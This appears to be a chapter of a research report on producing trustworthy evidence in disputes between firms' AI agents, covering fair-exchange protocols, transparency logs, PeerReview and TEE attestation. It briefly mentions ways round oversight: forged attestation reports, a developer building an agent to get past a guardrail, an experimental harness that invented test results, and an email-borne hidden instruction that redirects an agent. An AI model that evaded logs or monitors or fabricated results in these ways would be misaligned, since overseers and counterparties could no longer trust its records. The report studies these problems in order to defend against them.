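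The contract can remove this advantage by letting the third party's statement replace the seller's. Pagnia and colleagues describe trusted parties that may issue a replacement for a missing signature. Even and colleagues mention a simpler institution, a "cancellation center". A signed contract becomes binding only if neither side cancels it at the center within an agreed period, so a firm that signs first and gets no signature back can withdraw.

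The same idea fits the cancelled order well. The contract would state that a cancellation counts from the moment the center records it, and that the seller must check with the center before dispatching anything. The buyer's agent would file its cancellation at 14:02 and get a dated receipt. If the center had no cancellation on file when the seller checked, it would give the seller a signed statement saying so, which would protect the seller if the buyer falsely claimed the next morning to have cancelled. The contract would also need a rule for a cancellation that arrived after the seller checked but before the lorry left.

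This arrangement relies on a fact that the center records instead of one that only the seller could know. Pagnia and colleagues point out that when an item loses value over time, only its recipient knows when it really arrived, and even a trusted third party cannot tell whether a claimed delay is genuine. Here, the center records when it received the cancellation, without relying on either firm's clock. Both firms must still trust the center to be honest and stay online.

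### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

Using a third party for every message is expensive. "Optimistic" protocols involve the third party only when an exchange goes wrong, on the assumption that most will go well. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, describes a way to lock a signature so that only the third party can unlock it. The recipient cannot use the locked signature but can check a mathematical proof that it contains the right one. A firm that holds its partner's locked signature can safely send its own, because the third party will unlock the partner's signature if the partner then quits.

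Either firm can also ask the third party to end the exchange at any time, so nobody has to choose a time limit. Earlier optimistic protocols needed one, and Asokan and colleagues point out that a long limit leaves an honest party waiting, while a short one exposes it to cheating. Their own protocol guarantees only that the third party will answer eventually, which might be after the lorry has left.

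For the cancelled order, an optimistic version could be simple. The agent sends its cancellation directly to the seller at 14:02. If the seller returns a signed receipt within two minutes, nobody else needs to know. If not, the agent lodges the cancellation with the center at 14:04, six minutes before dispatch. The center would handle far fewer cancellations this way, but the seller would have to check with it before every dispatch or receive its alerts.

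Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic protocol that lets both sides finish in reasonable time, a player who waits before calling the third party gives the other player an advantage. For example, if the buyer waits two minutes for a receipt, the seller has two minutes to look for another customer before deciding whether to acknowledge the cancellation. An agent sending the messages could wait only a few seconds, which would make the advantage much smaller.

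Designs for agent commerce have only begun to address how to settle disputes. *Agent-OSI* (2026) finds that dispute handling, including for goods that never arrive, is especially under-specified in a common type of agent payment. It calls for agreed time limits, admissible evidence and roles for arbitrators. *ADRP* (2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, has an arbitrator sign a ruling that releases, refunds or splits money held in escrow. Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts name the arbitrator, the standard of evidence and the cancellation period for high-value deals. An arbitrator still needs evidence, such as the signed receipt or the center's record.

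### Proofs from an ordinary web session

All of these arrangements need the seller to agree to something in advance. A technique called TLSNotary avoids this by producing evidence from TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages, without any changes to the seller's server.

A saved copy of a normal TLS session doesn't prove to an outsider what the server sent. The server identifies itself with a certificate at the start, but the two sides then protect their messages with shared secret keys. The buyer could therefore write "Your order is cancelled" itself and encrypt it exactly as the seller's server would.

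TLSNotary prevents this by splitting the buyer's half of the session with another party, the notary:

1. The buyer's software connects to the seller's website. The buyer and the notary each hold only a share of the secrets, so neither can run the session alone.
2. They encrypt and decrypt the messages through a joint computation in which neither reveals its share. Only the buyer learns what the messages say.
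3. When the session ends, the notary signs a short cryptographic summary of the transcript, which fixes its contents.
4. The buyer shows a judge the relevant parts of the transcript. The judge checks them against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies these web proofs to AI agents. In the cancelled-order dispute, the agent could cancel through the seller's website at 14:02 with a notary taking part. If the site replied "Cancellation received", the buyer could prove that the seller's own server sent those words, even if the seller later deleted its records of them. A dated signature from the notary would also show that the reply came before the dispatch.

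The proof covers what the server sent, which may be false or unhelpful. A seller wanting to leave no evidence could have its site return a page that acknowledges nothing. The buyer also decides which sessions to notarise and which parts to reveal. According to *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024), the buyer can black out sensitive data before showing the transcript. Redaction protects passwords and prices, but it could also hide a line that made the cancellation conditional, so a judge should be wary of gaps near the key sentence. The buyer also cannot notarise an ordinary session after a dispute begins, because it has already held all the keys.

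The proof is also reliable only if the notary does not help the buyer. If the two pool their shares, they have the complete keys and can forge any reply. The notary's signature on the forgery will pass every check, so the seller could not detect it from the proof. The *Review* warns that anyone who accepts a notary's signature must trust the notary absolutely.

The person who needs convincing, such as an arbitrator, can instead take the notary's place in the live session. The arbitrator would then not have to trust an outside notary, but would have to be available whenever an agent might cancel. A standing notary is more practical for agents that trade all day. The seller has little reason to accept a notary that the buyer picked and pays, so the two firms would do better to name one in the contract, before either knows which of them will need the proof.

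## What does a shared or public log add, and what can it still hide?

A notary or a cancellation center can settle a dispute only if both firms trust it not to change its records afterwards. A shared log requires less trust, because its users can check whether its keeper has altered or removed an entry. The design addresses two weaknesses of a hash chain that only one firm holds. The firm can rebuild the chain after an edit, and it can show different versions to different people.

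Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source package of the same name, which keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions. An operator could delete records and recompute the chain. As a partial fix, an outside party can regularly store the record count and the latest hash to expose such changes.

Checking one entry in a hash chain against a later hash requires every entry in between. A judge interested in a single cancellation would have to go through many unrelated entries, some of them confidential.

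### How a Merkle tree proves that an entry is in the log

Transparency logs avoid this by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the keeper builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash these in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise for h34, h56 and h78.
3. Hash the results in pairs, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. Hash those two together to get a single hash, the root.

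The keeper signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint.

Suppose the cancellation is entry 3. The buyer gives the judge the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The judge hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the checkpoint, the cancellation is in the log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof, and the judge never sees the other seven entries.

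Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a newer state of the log still contains everything in an older one. When the log had six entries, its root was H(h1234, h56). Now that it has eight, the keeper supplies h1234, h56 and h78. An outsider combines h1234 and h56 and checks the result against the old root. The outsider then combines h56 with h78, combines h1234 with the result, and checks this final hash against the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order.

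This works only if someone outside has saved the old root. Otherwise, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns, the log's keeper could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without anyone being able to tell.

### When the keeper shows each side a different log

A dishonest keeper could maintain two trees, one with the buyer's cancellation and one without, and show each firm the tree that suits it. Both firms would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Computer scientists call this a split view.

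The firms can expose it by comparing checkpoints. If both hold a checkpoint for eight entries and the roots differ, the keeper has signed two contradictory statements, and any third party can check this proof. If one firm's checkpoint covers six entries and the other's covers eight, they can demand a consistency proof, which the keeper cannot produce. But the keeper may guess correctly that two of its users will never compare checkpoints.

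With witnesses, users do not need to find each other. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed. According to transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying a consistency proof between the old checkpoint and the new one. Users reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

Honest witnesses can rule out a split view only if users require signatures from more than half of them. If users require two out of three, two contradictory checkpoints need four signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. Requiring two out of five gives no such protection, because the keeper could show one tree to two witnesses and the other tree to two more. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, a split view needs at least 2*k*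 − *n* dishonest witnesses. Witnesses need few resources because they don't have to store or read the entries, but their signatures are no evidence that the entries are true.

### What Certificate Transparency caught, and how late

The web already depends on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches that the site controls its address. A careless or compromised authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. In 2011, attackers used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how that attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where the owner of an address can look for certificates they didn't request.

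Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from at least two logs to include it. According to an early draft of the standard by Laurie, a promise is enough at first because anyone who has seen it can later demand an inclusion proof, and a log that cannot supply one has broken its promise.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also describes a case in which the system worked slowly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both one of these logs and a service that alerts customers to such certificates. It still did not notice them until September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued.

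Cloudflare attributes this to three failures: its alerts did not work for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filtering was too limited to handle its many legitimate certificates, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Its staff also misjudged two private reports before acting on a post to a public mailing list on 3 September. Zhang (2025) publicly listed the certificates in *Incident Report* the same day and noted that three were still valid.

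Once Cloudflare started looking, the logs let it find nine of the twelve certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, without needing Fina's permission to search. The investigators of the July 2026 attack, by contrast, had to ask OpenAI for every transcript.

Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one", because most programs that use 1.1.1.1, unlike browsers, accept unlogged certificates. Fina could have issued a usable certificate without logging it. Cloudflare searched the logs and found no other unauthorised certificates, but that search cannot rule out unlogged ones. The logs also could not show what happened to the private keys. Fina said it had destroyed them, and Cloudflare could not verify this, though it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

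*What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes such logs as a way for users to spot inconsistencies and respond promptly, but this works only if users check the logs. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people who have verified that the log's keeper behaved correctly easily forget to check the entries themselves for problems. A log of agents' actions would therefore need someone whose job is to read it. In the cancelled-order dispute, the seller's software would have to check the log for cancellations before every dispatch.

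### PeerReview: logs that other nodes replay

Certificate logs contain documents, while disputes between agents are mostly about messages. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for computers that exchange messages but belong to owners who may not trust each other. Each computer, or node, keeps its own log rather than writing to a central one, and several other nodes serve as its witnesses. Unlike the witnesses of a transparency log, they read the entries and check the node's behaviour.

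If the buyer's and the seller's systems were both nodes, a cancellation would work like this:

1. The buyer's node logs the cancellation and sends it with a signed hash that covers its log up to that entry.
2. The seller's node logs the arrival and returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log. Each firm now has proof that the other logged the message.
3. Each firm forwards the other's signed hashes to the other's witnesses. The seller's witnesses ask for all the log entries that these hashes cover and check that they form a single chain.
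4. The witnesses run a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the software the seller should be using, on the inputs in the seller's log. They compare its outputs with the logged ones.
5. If the seller never acknowledges the cancellation, the buyer sends it to the seller's witnesses, who pass it on and wait for a response.

The check for a single chain catches a node that keeps two logs. Suppose a node has ten units of storage, grants eight to one client and five to another, and keeps a separate log for each. Each log looks correct on its own, but the witnesses receive signed hashes from both clients and find that no single chain contains them all.

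PeerReview distinguishes exposed nodes from suspected ones. Witnesses expose a node when they have proof of misconduct that never expires and that anyone can check. If a node fails to answer, they only suspect it, because a slow network looks the same as a refusal. The suspicion ends when the node responds. Under the system's assumptions, honest nodes never expose another honest node or suspect it forever.

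This would put some pressure on a seller that ignores cancellations, since honest nodes can refuse to deal with it while it is under suspicion. But PeerReview guarantees only eventual detection. The seller could ship the goods at 14:10, acknowledge the cancellation at 14:12 and be in good standing again. To help the buyer, the witnesses would also have to record when they passed the message on, and the contract would have to give that time some effect.

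The witnesses also miss misconduct that never affects a message to an honest node, so two colluding nodes can hide each other's misconduct. And they have to accept what a node reports about the outside world. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and nobody can refute it without another source.

Complete detection is expensive. In a network of 1,000 nodes of which up to a tenth may be dishonest, each node needs 100 witnesses to be sure of having an honest one, and the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes. Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limits the system to hundreds of nodes. Accepting a small risk makes it much cheaper. If *N* is the number of nodes, *f* the dishonest fraction and *P* the acceptable chance that any node has only dishonest witnesses, each node needs about

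ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln *f*

witnesses, rounded up. With 1,000 nodes, a tenth of them dishonest, and a risk of one in a thousand, that comes to six witnesses each.

### What survives when the node is a language model

Replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, points out that re-running a language model cannot reproduce its output. An honest agent's replay could therefore differ from its log. Witnesses would be wrong to expose the agent for that, but if they ignored such differences, an operator could blame any misconduct on the model.

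| PeerReview's guarantee | With a language model in the node |
|---|---|
| Each side can prove that the other logged a message | Survives, because it needs only signatures |
| Witnesses expose a node that keeps two logs | Survives, because it needs only hashes and signatures |
| Witnesses suspect a node that does not respond | Survives |
| Witnesses expose a node that departs from its program | Survives only for the software around the model |

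Part of the last guarantee can survive because PeerReview lets designers leave some of a node's functions unchecked. An operator could treat the model as one of these and log its replies as inputs to the harness. The witnesses could then replay the harness and check that it sent the messages specified in the replies and enforced fixed rules, such as a spending limit. They could check whether the replies came from the model only if its provider supplied a copy, and they could not check whether the replies were sensible.

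Replaying the harness is still difficult in practice. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that replays agent runs with stored model replies. The system made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten tool-using workloads finished, because it did not also substitute stored tool replies.

### Missing, withheld and false entries

Even a log with sound proofs and honest witnesses can mislead its readers in three ways, each with a different remedy.

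| Problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody entered the event | Give an action no effect without proof that it is in the log | Actions wait for the log and stop if it goes offline |
| The keeper leaves an entry out of its answer to a query | Read the whole log, or use a tree that can prove absence | Storage and bandwidth, or a second structure that someone must check |
| The entry was false when its writer made it | Compare it with a record by someone with a different interest | The other party's cooperation, and no protection if the two collude |

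The remedy for missing entries is to reject anything that is not logged, as browsers do with certificates. In the cancelled-order dispute, the contract could make a cancellation valid only once it is logged, which would give the buyer's agent a strong reason to log it. This does not help if both parties want secrecy, as colluding pricing agents would.

Withheld entries are a problem for Figuera's receipt scheme, in which the buyer searches a public log for receipts that carry the hash of its agent's token. If four receipts match, the log's keeper could return only three, each with a valid inclusion proof. A tree that stores entries in order of arrival offers no short proof that nothing else matches. The buyer could instead download the whole log, which is about 467 megabytes for a million of these 467-byte receipts. Another option is a verifiable map, which gives each possible key a fixed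 place in the tree, so a short proof can show what value is stored there or that the place is empty. Someone then has to check that the map matches the log, and transparency.dev describes the map mode of its own log software, Trillian, as experimental.

No arrangement of hashes can correct a false entry, for the reasons formalized in Zhao's proofs. But requiring early entry makes lying harder, because a seller that has to log its account of the afternoon by 14:15 must choose a story before it knows what evidence the buyer has.

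### Designs for logs shared between firms

Reid and colleagues propose a shared log to solve the problem of records that nobody can join up across firms. Their August 2026 framework combines three controls. A common identity system links each agent to a firm that any counterparty can verify. Each firm signs the part of the record that covers its own agents' actions, which commits it to that account. The signed parts then go into a tamper-evident log that every participant can check.

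Two IETF drafts fill in more of the detail. Both are works in progress by individuals, and neither is an adopted standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which deals with an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To find out which agent was at fault, an auditor would use four types of record:

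- interaction records, such as the user's request or approval;
- action records, made where a call to a tool or service takes effect;
- delegation records, which show what authority one agent gave another;
- authorization transition records, which show each change in what an agent may do.

The request carries a shared identifier so that the auditor can join records from different firms. An auditing service separate from the agent signs the records and registers them with a transparency log. For the purchasing agent whose limit fell from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, the authorization records would show which limit applied when the agent closed the deal.

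The draft also allows each agent to keep its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it deals with. This is simpler but requires more trust in the agent's operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that neither arrangement solves the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of collusion among the operators in every role. The seller in the cancelled-order dispute may be a service that refuses to record what happened.

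Mih's July 2026 draft describes three levels of checks that an auditor makes after receiving the records. The auditor checks that the records refer to each other correctly, that each record is valid in its own format, and that the whole set supports the stated conclusion. Two auditors with the same records and rules must reach the same result, so no language model may judge the evidence during the check.

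Reaching the same result can be difficult. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of shared test cases. The remaining disagreement came from an assumption that neither side had stated.

Firms may also use the same word differently. Each record format must come with a fixed list that translates its terms into a common vocabulary, and an auditor cannot use a term missing from the list to support a favourable conclusion. If both logs say "cancelled", but the list translates the buyer's term as "cancellation requested" and the seller's as "cancellation accepted", the auditor can see that the logs describe different events.

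The draft also distinguishes acknowledgement from mutual attestation, in which each firm signs its own account and acknowledges the other's. A seller that acknowledges a cancellation confirms only that it received the message, not that the message arrived in time, and an auditor must not treat the acknowledgement as agreement about timing. Mih leaves much of the method, including the format of the rules and a full threat analysis, to later versions.

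### What encrypted entries still reveal

Firms could log only hashes or encrypted records to keep the contents private, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the entry would still show that an interaction took place, and when. The identifiers that let an auditor join records also reveal who took part in a piece of work, roughly how big it was, and how it passed between participants.

A competitor could learn a lot from the log entries without decrypting them. If a manufacturer's agents start exchanging hundreds of messages a day with a battery supplier, a rival could guess that a new product is coming. A sudden fall in entries between two firms might mean they are in a dispute. Queries can also reveal information, since anyone who requests an inclusion proof shows the log's keeper which entry interests them.

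Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the history of a request with a meaningless code when it leaves the firm. Only the firm that sent the request would keep the key. This protects its business, but an auditor would then depend on that firm, which may be the one under investigation, to link the records.

### Who would run the log

Reid and colleagues do not say who would keep their shared log. Finding someone may be hard. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel observe in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that the parties may be competitors who are reluctant to cooperate and share information.

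If the seller ran the log, it could refuse to enter the buyer's cancellation, and the witnesses would not notice, because the log would still be consistent without the entry. A marketplace that hosts both firms' agents could run the log instead. It has less at stake in any single order, but it sees all their business and may favour the sellers who pay its fees. Alternatively, the contract could name two logs with different operators and treat a cancellation as valid if it appears in either. The seller would then have to check both logs before dispatching each order.

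Firms that can't agree on who should keep a shared log could each run their own under outside supervision. *CLL* (2026), another unfinished IETF draft, describes a log whose operator sends signed checkpoints to witnesses, who check that each checkpoint is consistent with the previous one. The witnesses don't need to see the entries, so this reveals much less than a shared log. But counterparties can't search the operator's log themselves.

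Witnesses also need funding. Kuan plans to fund Halo-record by selling a hosted witness service, and its likely customers are the firms whose logs it would check. He told Help Net Security that vendors adopt the package because "it closes deals", though most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. A counterparty could store the operator's checkpoints itself, which takes very little space, to avoid relying on a witness that the operator pays.

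## Can trusted hardware do the observing?

Witnesses can stop an operator from rewriting a log, but the operator's software still decides what goes into it. Trusted hardware lets an outsider check which program wrote a record, even though the program ran on someone else's machine. In the cancelled-order dispute, the seller could rely on the processor in the buyer's computer instead of on the buyer, as long as the buyer cannot tamper with the processor.

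### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so even an administrator who controls the operating system should be unable to read or change what the program is doing. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes how chipmakers have since moved to "confidential virtual machines", which protect an entire operating system and everything running on it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Nvidia offers similar protection for the GPUs that run AI models.

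Isolation alone would not help the seller, who cannot see from outside what the TEE contains. Remote attestation adds a signed report from the hardware about which program it loaded. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, applies an IETF architecture for such reports to AI agents. The architecture has three roles. The attester is the machine in question, here the buyer's. The verifier examines the machine's report, and the relying party, here the seller, acts on the result. The seller could do its own verifying or leave it to a firm that both sides accept. A check works as follows:

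1. The buyer's machine loads the agent program into the TEE. The processor hashes the program and its starting configuration. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key that the buyer cannot read. The program can add a hash of its own, for example of a message it has just sent.
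4. The verifier checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the processor's key to one that the manufacturer publishes, so an ordinary program cannot pose as a processor.
5. The verifier checks that the report contains its nonce. Without this freshness check, the buyer could replay a report from last month, when the machine ran a different program.
6. The verifier compares the measurement with the hash of the approved version.

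Sokolov tried this with made-up data on a software emulation of a security chip. The verifier accepted a good report and flagged a swapped model and a replayed report. It also rejected a false record of the agent's action paired with a genuine report, because the report was tied to the hash of the original record. An emulator has no hardware to protect its key, so the test shows that the protocol works but not that any chip is secure.

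A virtual machine keeps loading drivers and programs after it starts, and the measurement may not cover them. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, cloud customers often get evidence about the hardware and the state at launch, but little or none about code that runs afterwards. So the seller would have to find out what the measurement covers before relying on it.

### Attesting the agent, or only its logger

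The buyer could run the whole agent in a TEE. The report would identify the harness and its instructions, and the model if it runs in the same protected system. A harness that invents test results, like the one in Dai and colleagues' experiment, would have a different hash from the approved version. But attestation doesn't remove faults in the approved version, so an attested copy of SWE-agent would still have left refused tool calls out of its logs.

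Alternatively, the buyer could run only a logger in the TEE. The logger is a small program that sits between the agent and the network. It creates its signing key inside the TEE and never releases it. The attestation report contains the matching public key, so the seller can tell that this logger signed each entry. The buyer can keep the agent secret and update it as often as it likes without changing the logger's hash. The logger is also easier to audit than a harness and a model because it is small.

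The logger records only what passes through it. If the buyer's staff can also reach the seller's server from a laptop, the log may be incomplete, as in Zhao's email case. One remedy is to give the logger the only copy of the credentials for the seller's system, so that every cancellation must pass through the logger.

The buyer still controls the machine's storage and power, so it can delete the log, restore an older copy or switch the machine off. A protected counter that numbers every entry, or checkpoints in an outside log, can reveal that an older copy was restored, but no hardware can make the buyer hand the log over.

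Without a TEE, a separate logger still depends on the operator. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for supercomputing centres that runs on each computer and signs evidence of which files an agent opened and which addresses it contacted. It detected all four kinds of attack they built, in which outsiders hijack a legitimate user's agent. But the design assumes that the centre's administrators, who control the monitor, are honest, so an outsider cannot use it to check the centre.

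### Proof that a safety check ran

Many people use agents that somebody else runs, and they have to take the developer's word that a safety check, or guardrail, screens the answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to replace the developer's word with evidence, while letting the developer keep the agent secret:

1. The developer loads a wrapper program into a TEE. It contains the guardrail, and its code is public. The TEE measures it.
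2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guardrail to the answer and, where relevant, to the agent's tool calls.
4. The TEE signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the message and the answer.
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the report.

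They built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered report, and all 100 with an altered answer. These trials confirm that the checks work as designed, but none included an attack on the TEE itself.

The system was 25% to 38% slower than the same agent without a TEE, depending on the task, and Jin and colleagues put the average at 34%. Creating a report took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took about 0.005 seconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole protected system has to fit in memory.

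Their own list of what not to trust is more informative than the overhead:

- The guardrail can be wrong. In their test of content safety, it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples.
- The developer can study the public code of the guardrail and build an agent that gets past it.
- A flaw in the wrapper could let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and skip the guardrail. Limiting the agent to text instructions, with no executable code, reduces this risk.
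- Amazon has to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.
- The wrapper called outside services for the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and for the guardrail's model, Llama Guard 3. The report shows which service it was programmed to call, but users still have to trust that service to run the right model.

Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as a proof of safety. The system also covers only answers whose reports a user checks. A developer could run a second copy with no guardrail, and users who never ask for a report would not notice. A valid report shows a counterparty that an approved check ran on this message, but it does not rule out that the agent sent others.

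### Several agents on one platform

Running each agent in its own protected virtual machine is expensive, and a report on one agent reveals little about the tools and models it depends on. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) proposes Omega, a system that runs many agents from different owners inside one protected virtual machine. Omega's core, the Trusted Agent Platform, separates the agents from one another and from the software that supervises them.

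The agents have no direct access to the network. When one wants to call a tool or send a message to another agent, the supervising software checks the request against a written policy and then forwards or refuses it. A policy might allow only certain recipients, or one purchase per task. The software also records each request and decision in a log that the agents cannot edit. It numbers the entries so that nobody can secretly restore an old version of the log.

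In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent's code 1.6. Repeating this for every task would be slow, so Omega measures these parts once and reuses the results. For each task, it adds only the user's input, the policy and the output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It also includes a nonce from the user. The final report covers the model, the agent, the policy and the answer together.

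Bodea and colleagues used a proof-checking program to verify that, if the hardware works as promised, a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. On web-based tasks, Omega took about 7% longer per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, a lighter form of separation with no TEE. The team tested a prototype that lacks the hardware barrier between the agents and the supervising software. They estimate that adding the barrier would slow the system by less than 0.1%, but nobody has shown that the finished system resists a hostile agent.

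*Sharing is caring* (2026) describes another design for components that distrust each other. It uses technology from the chip designer Arm, and its attestation covers a whole chain of processing steps. Outside services remain a gap in any such design. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this field, places outside tools beyond the protected boundary, and the seller's order system would be one of them.

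### What attestation would settle about the cancelled order

Suppose the buyer had run an approved agent and logger in a TEE, and the log contains a cancellation at 14:02. If the hardware is sound and only the logger has the signing key, the seller could establish that the buyer's staff did not add that entry the next morning. That would rule out one explanation for the conflict between the two logs.

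Like the operator's gateway, the logger would record that the message left, but not that it arrived, and the buyer controls the cable in between. The recorded time may also come from the buyer's clock.

The log would be much stronger evidence if it included the seller's reply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (the stated program produced the output) from data integrity (here, the data came from the stated source). A program in a TEE can open an encrypted connection to the seller's website, check the site's certificate and record the reply. The TEE then does the job of the notary in TLSNotary, and its record is likewise only as useful as the site's reply.

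Allen and colleagues add that the program can prove where data came from but not that it is true. The buyer's agent might have cancelled because data from a warehouse system indicated that the goods were no longer needed. If an employee had entered a false stock figure, the attested agent would have acted on it and every check would have passed.

Attestation also reveals little about whether the model behaved well. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so confirming an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email could lead an approved agent to cancel an order the buyer wanted, without changing the measurement.

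Putting both firms' agents on one platform would settle more. If Omega's supervising software passed a cancellation from the buyer's agent to the seller's, its log would record that the message was sent and received, and neither firm could edit that log. But the seller's order system would still be outside the platform, and the two firms would have to agree in advance on where to run their agents. Software that forwards encrypted messages and keeps dated copies, like the telegraph company in Hart and Moore's model, might achieve much the same with less effort.

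### Why a secret program needs an auditor who has read it

A measurement is a hash of the program a machine has loaded. The seller can confirm that the buyer's machine loaded a program with a certain hash, but can't tell from the hash whether that program records every cancellation or only those that suit the buyer. If the code is public, anyone can read it, build the program and check that its hash matches the measurement. The hashes will match only if building the same code twice gives exactly the same file.

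Firms often want to keep their agents' code secret. An outsider then needs an auditor. The auditor reads the code under a confidentiality agreement, builds the program, computes its hash and signs a statement such as "the program with this hash logs every outgoing message". The seller checks the auditor's signature and compares the hash in the statement with the one in the attestation report. The auditor never has to visit the buyer's machine, and the buyer cannot swap in another program without changing the hash.

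Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this approach to a public agency that uses AI to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. For each proposal, a TEE produces a signed record with hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model and its rules, and the score. An appeal board can then confirm that the agency used the declared version of the model and rules and did not change the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the record does not establish whether the score was fair, which requires tests of the model and human review.

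Bicakci extends work on "attestable audits", in which the safety tests themselves run inside a TEE. Outsiders can then check that the published results came from a particular model without trusting the tester's computers or staff.

Every update breaks the link between an audit and a hash, because even a harmless correction creates a program that nobody has audited. The auditor must also check whether the program could load new code or instructions after the measurement. Otherwise the hash might cover only a small loader, which the operator could use to run anything.

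### The operator has the machine

In 2025, security researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on server TEEs. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the first two worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5, so it affects the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

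Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the equipment for these attacks costs under 1,000 dollars, which is within reach of hobbyists. Earlier work had suggested about 170,000. They obtained a key from Intel machines that passed as fully up to date, and could use it to sign reports for programs that no TEE protected. They also made ordinary GPU workloads pass Nvidia's attestation. Someone with such a key could run a logger that falsifies records while attesting that an accurate one is running.

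According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as out of scope, so customers have to make sure they trust whoever houses the machine. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix current processors with a microcode update, the usual patch for a processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for more robust hardware as unrealistic.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys. It also cites the FABRICKED attack, which bypasses SEV-SNP's protections.

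All this undermines attestation in the cancelled-order dispute, where the seller wants a record that binds the buyer. A buyer that is also the operator has both the machine and the administrator's password. It could buy equipment to forge reports for less than a tenth of the price of the order, and use it again in the next dispute. An attestation from the buyer's premises is still useful against a faulty agent, a careless employee or an outside hacker, but it is weak evidence if the buyer is prepared to cheat.

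The seller is better protected if the buyer rents the machine from a cloud company. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres are much harder to attack physically, and the buyer's staff cannot enter the building. The seller then has to trust the cloud company to keep them out and not to help them. The TEE is still useful because the cloud company does not have to write the log, understand it or see its contents.

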